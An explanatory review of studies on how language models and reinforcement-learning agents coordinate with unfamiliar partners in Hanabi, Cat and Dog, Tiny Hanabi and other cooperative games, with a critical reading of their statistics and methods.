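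The prompt may have caused other problems because it listed the hints each card had received but described only the most recent moves. Under these conventions, a hint's meaning depends on which cards already had hints when the player gave it, so if DeepSeek-R1 didn't act on a hint immediately, it might not have been able to work out the meaning later. Off-Belief Learning agents, by contrast, have a memory of the whole game.

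The rules prompt printed in the paper also swaps the numbers of information tokens and lives, giving the team three tokens and eight lives instead of eight tokens and three lives. The model had some chance to correct for this, because the prompt also includes the rule that losing "all three" lives ends the game, and each position's description includes the number of lives left. But a model playing as if it had eight lives would take too many risks. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with corrected numbers.

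These explanations don't account for DeepSeek-R1's much better results with three players, where the conventions added only 0.24 points. The difference may be partly due to the seating. In two-player games, DeepSeek-R1 always had one proxy as its partner. In three-player games, it sometimes joined two proxies, which could cooperate with each other, and sometimes took two seats itself. Separate scores for these two arrangements would help explain the result, but the paper reports only the combined average.

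### Which trained agents do language models beat?

Language models compare best with agents that learned a private code in self-play. GPT-4-turbo scored higher than the Simplified Action Decoder with both new partners, but with so few games, only its four-point lead with the level-4 partner is reasonably clear. DeepSeek-R1 scored eight points more than independent PPO in the three-player challenge. With two players, it scored about the same as PPO when it had the conventions and clearly lower without them.

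Agents trained to play with unfamiliar partners are harder to outscore. In the two-player challenge, DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than all of them, including Other-Play and Fictitious Co-Play. With three players, it outscored Fictitious Co-Play and the agent trained as a best response to a clone by about three points. It also scored higher than Other-Play and the improved clone, but those differences could be due to chance.

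The three-player baselines were probably weaker than reinforcement learning allows. The best-response agent averaged 18.80, about four points more than DeepSeek-R1, when it learned from a clone of the full set of human games. The plain PPO agents used the same small randomness bonus that led to very poor cross-play in Forkel and colleagues' three-player tests. An agent trained with a larger bonus and the text-based agent R3D2 would both be obvious candidates to test with the human proxies. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports that one version of R3D2 stayed above 15 points in cross-play with three, four and five players, where Other-Play did poorly.

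DeepSeek-R1 is also an old model now. It is the only language model on the initial leaderboard for the challenge (AH2AC2), and no later paper appears to report a newer model's score with the proxies. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) uses the challenge's released human games to study conventions. The evidence therefore suggests that in early 2025 the best trained agents were much better partners than DeepSeek-R1 in two-player Hanabi, but it doesn't settle which were better with three players.

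## What happens when partners have no agreed convention?

A full game of Hanabi requires planning, memory and inference about the partner all at once, so it is hard to tell why DeepSeek-R1 lost so many games. Hayler and colleagues therefore tested language models in nine much smaller games, each built around a single difficulty. They consider success in these games necessary but not sufficient for real-world coordination.

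The researchers used text agents, which choose one action at a time, and code agents, which write a function for each player before the game starts. Because a code agent writes a complete strategy, they can combine the first player's function from one run with the second player's from another, just as they would pair RL agents from separate training runs. A text agent never states its strategy, so they estimated it by giving the model the same position 100 times and counting its choices.

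The prompts explained the cross-play test to both kinds of agent and asked them to do well in it. The prompt for code agents also warned that incompatible conventions often cause failures.

### When does a signal pay in Cat and Dog?

Hu and colleagues illustrated Off-Belief Learning with Cat and Dog, a game in which Bob tries to guess which pet is behind a wall. Alice can use a light to signal which animal it is at no loss of points, give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Bob gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one, or he can end the game for 0.5 points.

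Removing the wall earns a sure 5 points. If Alice relies on the light instead, and Bob guesses correctly with probability p, the team can expect

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

The signal is worth more on average than the 5 points Alice gets by removing the wall only if p, the probability that Bob reads the light as she does, is above 0.75. If she has no idea how Bob reads it, p is 0.5 and the signal is worth 0 points, so even ending the game would be better. If 70% of possible partners read the light as she does, the signal is worth 4 points, so removing the wall is still better.

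Bob's threshold is much lower. Once Alice has used the light, not guessing is worth only 0.5, so Bob should guess whenever he is more than 52.5% sure. Alice therefore can't count on him to refrain from guessing when he is uncertain.

### Opposite codes that both seemed natural

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other". It considered removing the wall but chose to try for 10 points, and it decided that turning on the light, as the active choice, would usually stand for the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a light is an active warning and so naturally means a dog, and it never considered ending the game.

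Gemini used its code consistently, so it did well when paired with a copy of itself. Several other models had no usable code. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it.

The published averages, standard errors and failure rates are enough to reconstruct the results for two models, each of which played 100 games with a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in 74 games. In the other 26, Bob guessed right 17 times (65%) and wrong 9 times, so these games averaged about 3 points instead of the 5 that removing the wall would have earned. Grok 4.1 Fast removed the wall in 3 games, and its guesses in the rest were right 44 times and wrong 53 times, about as good as tossing a coin.

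Two small open models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the safe strategy in both roles. As Alice they removed the wall, and as Bob they ended the game if they got only a light signal. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a Qwen3 model with about a trillion parameters, did much worse.

Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical copy. A model with a stable idea of the natural code could now use it to earn 10 points. But GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and turned the light on for both animals. When Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think saw a dog, they removed the wall only about half the time, down from over 95%.

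A likely reason is that a text agent only has to decide about the animal in front of it. Whether it sees a cat or a dog, using "light on" to mean that animal seems natural. But the light is useful only if the agent would have left it off for the other animal. Code agents have to write down both cases, and their programs averaged 9.75 points in self-play.

### Reasoning effort and newer models

GPT-5 mini did worse in Cat and Dog when it was set to reason for longer before answering, averaging 3.23 points at low effort and 0.86 at high effort. The researchers found that longer reasoning made it more likely to invent a convention and assume its partner shared it. They report the same tendency for Grok 4.1 Fast, but the differences between its average scores at the three effort settings (1.20, −0.75 and 0.41) could be due to chance.

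Three newer models were more likely to remove the wall at higher effort, though to very different degrees:

| Model as Alice | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. By contrast, Gemini 3 Pro relied on its own code, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro removed the wall in all 20 games it played as Alice in a later test with four different models as Bob. So a model's general ability poorly predicts how it will play this game, and results for one version may not hold for the next.

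Some reasoning seems necessary. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, the two models that had played safest, made much worse choices with step-by-step reasoning turned off.

### Failures in seven of nine games

Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 also played all nine games as text agents, each paired with a copy of itself. The table shows how often a game ended in failure, by the researchers' definition.

| Game | What the pair has to do | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
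|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Avoid relying on a code they don't share | 53% | 9% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Play a similar game for ten rounds and develop a code | 4% | 16% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted | Do the same when Alice can't see which signal her button sends | 8% | 14% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Find the one code that earns the maximum | 23% | 10% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Choose between two equally good codes and a safe option | 21% | 20% |
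| Matrix Game | Pick the same one of many equally good cells | 34% | 22% |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that can't hold both players for long | 14% | 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap places through a gap that fits one player | 0% | 2% |
| Permuted Levers | Match levers over ten rounds, with different numbering for each player | 2% | 2% |

Hayler and colleagues conclude that both models fail at a high rate in every game except the last two. This conclusion depends on how they define failure. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, a team fails if it scores below 50 points over ten rounds, the total it would earn by always playing safe. Grok 4.1 Fast failed in only 2 of 50 games and averaged 95.8 points, close to the maximum of 100. In Permuted Levers, a team fails only if it never matches in ten rounds, so the models passed even though they averaged just 6.1 and 7.2 matches.

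The two ad-hoc games show that models can develop a code when they get feedback. If Alice signals consistently, Bob can end the first round early for 0.5 points, find out afterwards which lever was correct, and understand her signals from then on. This strategy alone would earn 90.5 points. The models were weakest in games where they had to succeed on the first try.

### How words help and mislead

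An RL agent usually receives observations and actions as numbers, so calling a signal "on" or "red" makes no difference to it. A language model reads the names, which can act as focal points (also called Schelling points). *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) credits focal points for people's advantage over purely rational players when players can't communicate.

Names can also change a model's choices when they shouldn't. Hayler and colleagues renamed the signals in Cat and Dog from "light on" and "light off" to "red light" and "blue light" without changing the payoffs. GPT models then removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. When playing as Alice, Qwen3-14B also became more likely to end the game, and more likely still when the rules were in German.

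Code agents often build their codes from the order of words. Some match "cat" with "on" because each comes first in its pair. Others treat the light as a binary digit, so "off" is 0 and stands for the first animal, "cat". Alphabetical order doesn't give the same code across languages either, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German.

Foerster and colleagues designed Tiny Hanabi, a two-player game, for the Bayesian Action Decoder. Each player gets a card, 1 or 2, that the other can't see. The first player chooses action A, B or C, and the second player sees this choice before choosing an action. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* explains that the pair always earns 8 points if both choose the middle action, but can earn 10 if the first action reveals the first player's card.

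In the original game, the only code that always earns 10 is A for card 2 and C for card 1. The alphabetical code, A for 1 and C for 2, earns nothing when the first player has a 2 and the second has a 1. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, Hayler and colleagues changed the payoffs so that both codes earn 10. The table shows average scores for programs written by Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

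| Game | Safe score | Self-play | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 5 | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 8 | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 8 | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |

When two codes were equally good, nearly all the programs settled on the alphabetical one and earned more than the safe 8 points. When one code was best, some programs chose it and others stuck with the alphabetical one, so pairs from different models scored less than they would have by ignoring their cards and playing B.

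Hayler and colleagues count Tiny Hanabi Fixed as a case where language models beat RL methods for unfamiliar partners, because those methods can't use the alphabet and would get only the safe score of 8. This follows from how the methods work, but the paper reports no score for an RL agent trained on this version. The advantage is also limited to code agents. As text agents, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 averaged 7.80 and 7.88 when paired with copies of themselves, slightly below 8.

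In another game, code agents could choose a lever worth 1.01 points, slightly more than the others, or a lever marked with a big red arrow. Either lever would have been a reasonable choice if all the agents had picked it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the 1.01-point lever.

### Jumping off a balcony

The Trampoline-Tiger game comes from *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (Hu, Sokota and colleagues, 2022). Alice stands on a balcony and can see whether Bob's lever would release a trampoline or a tiger. Bob sees only whether Alice jumps, and then decides whether to pull the lever. The pair succeeds if Alice jumps and Bob releases a trampoline to catch her.

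The best strategy is for Alice to jump only if there is a trampoline and for Bob to pull the lever only if she jumps. Bob can work this out by asking why Alice would jump. She would gain nothing by jumping if a tiger were behind the lever, so there must be a trampoline.

RL agents have trouble finding this strategy because both players have to change their behaviour together. Any jump ends badly for Alice if Bob never pulls the lever, and Bob has no reason to pull it if Alice never jumps. Hu and colleagues found that standard methods usually settled on doing nothing. Programs written by various language models found the best strategy, and they worked with each other because no other strategy was equally good.

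This result is some evidence that models can reason about why a partner acts. However, a code agent writes both players' parts, so it could instead find the strategy by comparing plans for the pair. The game has also been public since 2022, so the models may have read its solution. Hu and colleagues' own planning algorithm finds the same strategy without a language model, by considering changes to both players' moves at once.

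### Matching people at Hint-Guess

In *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) designed a game in which similarity between cards can replace an agreed code. Each card has a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. Two players, a hinter and a guesser, hold five cards each and can see both hands. Only the hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target. The hinter shows one of its own cards, and the guesser has to pick the target.

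A hint is obvious when it matches the target card exactly or shares its number or letter. Other hints require the guesser to think about what the hinter could have done instead. Suppose the hinter holds 1B and 3C, the guesser holds 1B and 2A, and the hint is 3C. 3C and 2A have nothing in common, but if the target were 1B, the hinter would have shown its own 1B, so the target must be 2A.

Ten students who played as both hinters and guessers averaged 0.75 correct guesses per game, compared with 0.28 for random guessing. RL agents with an ordinary network averaged 0.85 in self-play but only 0.27 when paired with agents from other training runs (cross-play). Other-Play raised the cross-play average to just 0.35, and Off-Belief Learning stayed at chance because it is designed to ignore signals that carry no penalty.

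Ma and colleagues did much better with a network that receives a description of each possible action along with the cards. Some of these agents learned to match similar cards and others to match dissimilar ones. Those that matched similar cards averaged 0.77 both with each other and with the students' hints, although none had trained on human play. But agents from different groups almost never interpreted each other's hints correctly, so a developer still had to pick an agent from the right group.

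According to Hayler and colleagues, language models playing as text agents also match the human average. In a closer test, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always gave the hint a person would give, whether the situation called for a match, a shared feature, reasoning by exclusion, or both similarity and exclusion. Grok 4.1 Fast did the same in the first three situations, but gave that hint in only 75% of games in the last. Each figure comes from only 12 games per model, and the models played with each other, not with people.

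People would be unlikely to make some of these mistakes. In one game, the target was 1B and the hinter simply showed its own 1B. GPT-5.4 guessed 1A because it had worked out an elaborate code for telling as many targets apart as possible, in which 1B stood for something else. Code agents routinely used similar schemes, sorting both hands and matching cards by position with rules that an independent partner would be unlikely to choose.

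### Hanabi with nine points

Hayler and colleagues tested whether the same problems occur in a longer game by having text agents play a version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks, three hint tokens and one life. The maximum score is 9. They report that the models scored well below the 7.7-point average of PPO agents trained with a large randomness bonus, the method Forkel and colleagues studied.

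In one game, the yellow 1 was already on its stack, so the second yellow 1 in GPT-5.2's hand was useless. An earlier hint had identified that card as a 1. GPT-5.2 then drew a red 1, which was playable, and Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" so that GPT-5.2 would recognise the new card and play it. GPT-5.2 assumed that a cooperative partner wouldn't hint useless cards, concluded that both 1s were playable, and played the older one. The team lost its only life and scored zero.

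GPT-5.2 was following the Good Touch Principle, a Hanabi convention that players hint only cards the team will eventually play. Many people follow it, but Gemini had not. A "red" hint would have pointed to the new card alone. As in Cat and Dog, each model relied on a meaning that the other had never agreed to.

### Written principles in the prompt

Hayler and colleagues suggest that developers using language models all add the same short text of general principles, called a coordination-friendly definition, to their prompts. This text is the equivalent of the general training method that developers may agree on in zero-shot coordination. Under the handwritten version, the agent must avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. To check for one, the agent considers whether an equivalent signalling code would work just as well, or whether the players' roles could be swapped.

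Including the principles in the prompt solved Cat and Dog for text agents. In a test with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, every pairing earned exactly 5 points in every game. Without the principles, the 16 pairings averaged 3.3 points. They averaged 4.3 when the prompt instead included examples of good coordination in three other games, but one of those games, Tiny Hanabi Fixed, has a safe option and two competing codes, as Cat and Dog does. With five games per pairing, the improvement from the examples could be due to chance.

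The principles reduced Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in six of the nine games and GPT-5.2's in five. Their average scores give a less favourable picture:

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, without principles | Grok 4.1 Fast, with | GPT-5.2, without principles | GPT-5.2, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.75 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 95.80 | 50.00 | 82.71 | 50.00 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted | 82.01 | 49.64 | 76.95 | 49.91 |
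| Tiny Hanabi | 7.38 | 8.22 | 8.92 | 7.64 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 7.80 | 7.78 | 7.88 | 7.20 |

In the ad-hoc games, the models stopped failing because they stopped trying to develop a code, which lost them between a third and a half of their points. Hayler and colleagues acknowledge this over-caution and say Off-Belief Learning would behave similarly, because it interprets a partner's past signals as if they were random. They prefer over-caution to the opposite error, which can be catastrophic. That is reasonable when a failure means a collision between two cars, but less so when a failed first round does little harm and teaches the players something.

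Code agents benefited less. The principles raised the average score of programs by different models from −0.51 to 4.46 points in Cat and Dog, but lowered it from 9.53 to 7.10 in Tiny Hanabi Fixed. The models shared the alphabetical code in that game even though it was arbitrary, and the principles discouraged them from using it.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 revise a set of principles over 20 rounds, keeping changes that helped Grok 4.1 Fast write compatible programs for Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The final set is about a third as long as the handwritten version and tells the agent to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might plausibly have. As a text agent, Grok 4.1 Fast did better with the final set than with the handwritten version, and programs by different models became modestly more compatible. Neither version improved the models' scores in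 the small Hanabi game.

### Weak theory of mind, or a failure to notice the problem?

In the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, Hayler and colleagues attribute the failures to a limited understanding of the coordination problem and poor reasoning about the partner's behaviour. In the later version, they add that the Cat and Dog results can't show whether the cause is weak theory of mind or a failure to recognise that no shared convention exists. They think both contribute.

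Judging from the transcripts, different models seem to fail for different reasons. GPT-5.2, as Bob, treated its own reading of the light as the natural one, so it apparently didn't notice the problem. Gemini 3 Pro noticed that the choice was arbitrary but signalled anyway. It may have overestimated the chance that Bob would agree, or it may have been averse to giving up 5 points, as the researchers found many models were.

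The success of the written principles shows that models can recognise an arbitrary code when a prompt tells them to check for one. But the prompt also tells them to avoid any such code, so they don't need to estimate what their partner believes.

Removing the wall isn't evidence of theory of mind either. A level-1 Off-Belief Learning agent removes it because it reads nothing into its partner's signals, and a model that is merely cautious would do the same.

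A more informative test would be to ask Alice, before she acts, how likely Bob is to read her signal correctly. Suppose he is as likely to be wrong as right. If she answers 90%, she has misjudged him. If she answers 50% and still uses the light, she has judged him correctly but failed to act on that judgment, because removing the wall is the better choice whenever the probability is below 75%. Hayler and colleagues don't report asking the models for this probability.

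## Does explicit belief reasoning or further training close the gap?

Text agents solved Cat and Dog with written principles, but the principles didn't help in the small version of Hanabi. Researchers have also tried more general remedies, either making a language model reason about its partner before each move or training it further.

### Removing the belief step in Hanabi

Agashe and colleagues built a Hanabi scaffold that makes GPT-4-turbo interpret its partner's actions before each move and check the move afterwards. They removed the interpretation step, and then both steps.

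| Scaffold | Average score |
|---|---|
| Interpretation and check | 13.3 |
| Check only | 10.3 |
| Neither | 4.3 |

The interpretation step added 3 points and the check added 6. Each average has a standard error of 0.88, which is consistent with three games per average. Assuming three games, the 95% confidence interval for the interpretation step is −0.5 to 6.5 points, so it may have had no effect. The interval for the check is 2.5 to 9.5 points, and without it the team lost all three lives in every game. Most of the benefit therefore came from the check, which catches mistakes but doesn't prompt the model to reason about its partner. The researchers never removed the check alone, so it isn't clear whether interpreting hints would help a model that still makes fatal errors.

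### Collab Escape and Collab Capture

Agashe and colleagues also tested the step in two chase games of their own, set in a maze of connected rooms. In Collab Escape, two agents must repair two generators to open an exit while an adversary hunts them. They win if either gets out, so one may have to lure the adversary away or sacrifice itself. In Collab Capture, the agents chase the adversary and can open or close doors with buttons in other rooms.

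| GPT-4-turbo | Escape rate | Turns to escape | Capture rate | Turns to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the partner-reasoning step | 83% | 4.60 | 100% | 3.50 |
| Without it | 50% | 2.00 | 100% | 4.75 |

(The published table appears to have the labels "escape rate" and "capture rate" the wrong way round.)

The researchers conclude that the step matters more in Collab Escape, where an agent has to consider what its partner needs, than in Collab Capture, where the agents can see everyone's position and the state of the doors. But they ran only three trials in each of two escape scenarios, so the difference in rates is between five escapes out of six and three out of six. If the step had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur more than half the time.

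*TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Prompting it to think about its partner raised the capture rate from 67% to 100% but left the escape rate at 75%. Both studies had few runs, so neither shows which game benefits more. Neither included a trained RL agent in these games.

### Theory of mind or extra computation?

A belief step also lets the model reason more before it acts. The extra reasoning alone can explain a gain, as the rock-paper-scissors tests with Mixtral showed, so a fair test would compare the belief step with a similar amount of other reasoning.

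Sivakumaran and colleagues included such a comparison. In their self-consistency condition, Qwen3-8B reasons about its next move three times and takes the majority choice, without being told to consider its partner. The table compares this condition with three prompting methods. SimToM has the model set out what it knows about the partner and then reason from the partner's perspective. Adaptive ToM, the method from Mu and colleagues, adjusts to the partner's depth of reasoning. The Overcooked scores are averages over three kitchens.

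| Method | Overcooked | Hanabi |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | 94.7 | 8.9 |
| Prompt to consider the partner | 96.4 | 9.6 |
| SimToM | 96.7 | 10.3 |
| Adaptive ToM | 98.9 | not tested |
| Majority vote over three attempts | 98.7 | 9.5 |
| Partner's real intention and next action supplied | 117.7 | not tested |

The simple prompt did about as well as the vote in Hanabi and slightly worse in Overcooked, so these results are not evidence that the prompt's small gains come from theory of mind. The vote is a demanding comparison, though, because it uses more computation than a single belief step.

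In the last row, supplying information about the partner raised the Overcooked score by 23 points, more than one extra soup per game. The small model's own guesses about the partner apparently weren't good enough to provide much of that benefit.

A more precise control would replace the interpretation in the belief step with one of the same length from a different moment or partner. If the score fell, the content of the interpretation would matter; otherwise, the extra reasoning would explain the gain. Nobody appears to have run this test on GPT-4-turbo in Hanabi.

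### A trained opponent in Guandan

Guandan is a Chinese card game in which two teams of two race to get rid of their cards. Players can't see each other's hands or talk. If both members of a team finish before their opponents, their team gets 4 points and the other team loses 4. In *Evaluating and Enhancing LLMs Agent Based on Theory of Mind in Guandan*, Yim, Chan and colleagues (2024) had teams of language-model agents play against DanZero+, an RL agent that plays at a human level.

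The researchers compared three ways of planning. Plain planning doesn't analyse the other players. First-order planning uses everyone's past moves to infer their cards and strategies. Second-order planning also considers what others believe about the agent's intentions. The table shows GPT-4-turbo's average scores over 40 games.

| Planning | Against random play | Against a rule-based program | Against DanZero+ |
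|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | +3.78 | +2.98 | −2.97 |
| First-order | +4.00 | +3.32 | −3.14 |
| Second-order | +4.00 | +3.40 | −0.88 |

Second-order planning improved the result against DanZero+ by about 2.1 points, which would be hard to explain by chance if the games were independent. All seven models in the study also did better against DanZero+ with second-order planning than with plain planning. Yim and colleagues call GPT-4 comparable to DanZero+, but its score of −0.88 means it still lost on average.

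The language models also had help from reinforcement learning. A player can have more than 80 legal moves, and the models rarely chose one far down the list. An RL model based on an agent called DanZero therefore scored the moves and passed on only the best five. Without this tool, GPT-3.5 with each of the three kinds of planning averaged −4.00 against DanZero+, the worst possible result. With it, the averages ranged from −3.40 to −3.00.

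Against the rule-based program, the tool raised GPT-3.5's score with plain planning from −1.80 to +2.40. First-order planning then added 0.6 points and second-order planning 0.5. The prompt's language mattered more than the tool, since the same agent averaged −3.00 with English prompts and +2.40 with Chinese ones.

The paper doesn't show how much the language model contributed, because it doesn't report results for an agent that always played the tool's first choice. It also doesn't compare second-order planning with other reasoning of the same length. The gain could also have come from reasoning about opponents, so it is weaker evidence about cooperation than a similar gain in Hanabi would be.

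### Testing hypotheses about a partner

The belief steps described so far produce an interpretation, but most don't check whether it was right. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built a GPT-4 agent that does this:

1. The model reads the record of the game and writes a hypothesis about the other player's strategy.
2. It uses its newest hypothesis and the best earlier ones to predict what that player will do next.
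3. Each hypothesis gains value if its prediction was right and loses value if it was wrong.
4. Once a hypothesis has a value above 0.7, the agent plans around it until the value drops again.

The value V of a hypothesis changes by the rule

V ← V + 0.3(r − V)

where r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. A hypothesis that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to pass the threshold, which brings it to 0.76. A single mistake then reduces it to 0.23, so the agent can quickly abandon a theory when its partner changes.

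The researchers tested the agent in Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games with ready-made partners and opponents. One game is a cooking task like Overcooked, in which each player is better placed to do part of the work. The table shows average rewards over five games with each kind of partner. PlanReAct is the same language-model agent without the theory-of-mind module. OPRE is an RL method that learns a set of broad responses to other players' behaviour.

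| Partner | Hypothetical Minds | PlanReAct | PPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 628.3 | 402.9 | 244.0 | 21.5 |
| Semi-skilled | 498.8 | 455.6 | 86.0 | 36.6 |
| Unhelpful | 426.8 | 292.6 | 0.0 | 62.0 |

The module added 225 points with the skilled partner, but even without it, PlanReAct outscored both RL agents. With the semi-skilled partner, the module's 43-point advantage is smaller than the standard error of either average. Much of the lead over the RL agents therefore came from the rest of the scaffold, which includes code that finds routes, or from GPT-4's general ability to plan.

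The trained baselines were also weak. Cross and colleagues explain that PPO had adapted to a partner that did its share of the work, so it earned no reward with one that didn't respond. The comparison didn't include an agent trained with partners of varying skill, which would have been a harder test.

However, OPRE outscored Hypothetical Minds in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where players have to collect resources before they can cooperate or defect, averaging 48.8 to 40.8 over ten kinds of partner. GPT-4 often identified the partner's strategy correctly but took inefficient routes across the map.

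The researchers also ran a version of their agent that tested and refined strategies without prompts about the other player's mind, which comes close to controlling for extra computation. In a competitive game based on rock-paper-scissors, this version did very well against opponents that adapted but struggled against those that always made the same choice. The prompts about other minds therefore seem to have helped beyond adding extra reasoning, at least against some opponents. They didn't run this version in the cooking game.

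The adaptive agent from Mu and colleagues also scores competing models of its partner, but it chooses among three fixed levels instead of writing new hypotheses. For example, it predicts a second-order partner by simulating a first-order agent inside that partner's reasoning.

### Learning from o3's ratings

Ramesh and colleagues used the records of their Hanabi tests to train the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They released two datasets. HanabiLogs has 1,520 games with the prompts and the models' answers, and HanabiRewards has 560 games in which the model that was playing also rated every legal move from −1 to 1.

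As a first step, training the small model to imitate answers by o3 and Grok-3-mini from HanabiLogs raised its score by about 21%. After this training, the model reliably hinted 1s early in the game and played them, which it had rarely done before.

Training on HanabiRewards worked much better. The small model made 16 attempts at each of about 6,000 prompts from o3's games. Each attempt earned the rating o3 had given to the chosen move, and the algorithm made better-rated attempts more likely. The model's score rose by 7.5 points (156%) with Sherlock, the prompt that includes the game engine's deductions, and by 6.6 points (138%) with Mycroft, which makes players keep their own notes.

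Judging by the percentages, the model averaged about 4.8 with Sherlock before training and 12.3 after. The researchers say this is about 3 points below o4-mini. They report a similar gap with Mycroft, but the trained model's implied score there, 11.4, is about what o4-mini averaged in the main Mycroft tests. They tested the trained model on new shuffles, with five games per team size, so o4-mini may have scored higher on those shuffles.

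The trained model's lead over GPT-4.1, the best model without reasoning training, is 52%, as the paper's abstract states. A later section gives the lead as 4.2 points, or 88%. The trained model averaged 12.3, so a 4.2-point lead puts GPT-4.1 at about 8.1, and 4.2 is 52% of 8.1. The 88% seems to come from dividing by the small model's original score of 4.8 instead.

Although this is reinforcement learning, it is closer to learning from a stronger model's judgement than from game results. If a hint looks useless to o3, training on the ratings makes it less likely, even if it would lead to an extra point three turns later. Training on the final score could make that hint more likely. The small model also can't discover a convention by trying it out with a partner, as self-play agents do. The paper calls the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards but acknowledges that the ratings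 aren't strictly verifiable.

A teacher's judgement has advantages too. Every move gets its own rating, so the algorithm doesn't have to infer which of 60 turns led to a good score. That may explain why so few examples were enough. A student that learns o3's general preferences may also be less likely to develop a private code, though the researchers didn't test the student with unfamiliar partners.

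After training, the model won more often in another cooperative task, the Group Guessing Game. In this game, ten agents each name a number, and the total has to match a hidden target within 50 rounds. The agents don't know how many others are playing or what they guessed, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. In two sets of 200 games, the trained model won 73.0% and 71.5%, compared with 61.0% and 60.5% before training.

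This improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not reflect better theory of mind. If the total is 30 too low and all ten agents add 10, they overshoot by 70. An agent that considers how others will react should make smaller changes, but so would one that is cautious by habit. The trained model also improved on a test of tracking events in long texts, so it may have become better at using the record of earlier rounds.

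### An RL agent that reads Hanabi as text

R3D2, the agent from *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, has a small pretrained language model inside a network trained on Hanabi through self-play reinforcement learning. The language model turns text into numbers but doesn't write out any reasoning.

An ordinary Hanabi network has a fixed output for each possible move. With two players there are 20 moves and with five there are 48, so a network built for one game can't play the other. R3D2 instead receives each legal move as a short phrase, such as "reveal blue 2", and estimates its value as

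Q(s, a) = f(s) · g(a)

Here f(s) represents the game so far, g(a) represents the move, and their dot product is a single number, which the agent can compute for any number of moves. Extra players only add lines to the text, so one network can learn all four team sizes at once.

In two-player games, R3D2 agents from separate training runs scored about as well together as with copies of themselves. The researchers used no list of symmetries and no special method for unfamiliar partners. They suggest the text made the symmetries easier to learn, because swapping red and blue changes only a few words.

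An agent that read the game as text but had a fixed list of moves did better in cross-play than the same method without text, though worse than R3D2. Starting from a pretrained language model made learning faster, but the model's weights still had to change during training. So R3D2 benefits from language, but it learned how to play from its own games.

In the same paper, the researchers trained versions of BERT, an older kind of language model, to imitate an Off-Belief Learning agent's moves from games that scored more than 20 points. These models averaged only about 10 points, while R3D2 averages at least 20 with two to four players, according to Ramesh and colleagues. This suggests that practice on the game matters a great deal, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of practice, because the BERT models learned from separate positions while R3D2 retains information from earlier turns.

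### Learning to predict a partner's thoughts

ToM2Vec, the method that Sivakumaran and colleagues introduced in 2026, trains a language model on its partner's reasoning. Words tend to commit a model to one guess about its partner, so the method represents the partner's possible thoughts as vectors instead. During training, two copies of Qwen3-8B face the same situation from different positions:

1. The partner writes out its reasoning.
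2. The method records the model's internal activity at the start, at the end and at eight points in between, which gives ten vectors.
3. The main agent, which can't see this reasoning, produces ten vectors from its own point of view.
4. Training makes the main agent's vectors more like the partner's.

The loss is

L = 1 − (1/10) Σₖ cos(ẑₖ, zₖ)

where ẑₖ is the agent's kth vector and zₖ is the partner's. The loss is zero when every pair points in the same direction. The game score plays no part in training. During a game, the agent produces its ten vectors first and then reasons in words with the vectors as part of its input.

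ToM2Vec raised the average Overcooked score from 94.7 to 106.7, about half the improvement from supplying the partner's real intention. It added only about 10% to the model's response time, so extra computation during the game can't easily explain why it beat the majority vote. In Hanabi, it raised the score from 8.9 to 11.3. A version trained to summarise the partner's reasoning in words scored 97.6 in Overcooked and 10.6 in Hanabi, though the difference from ToM2Vec in Hanabi could be due to chance.

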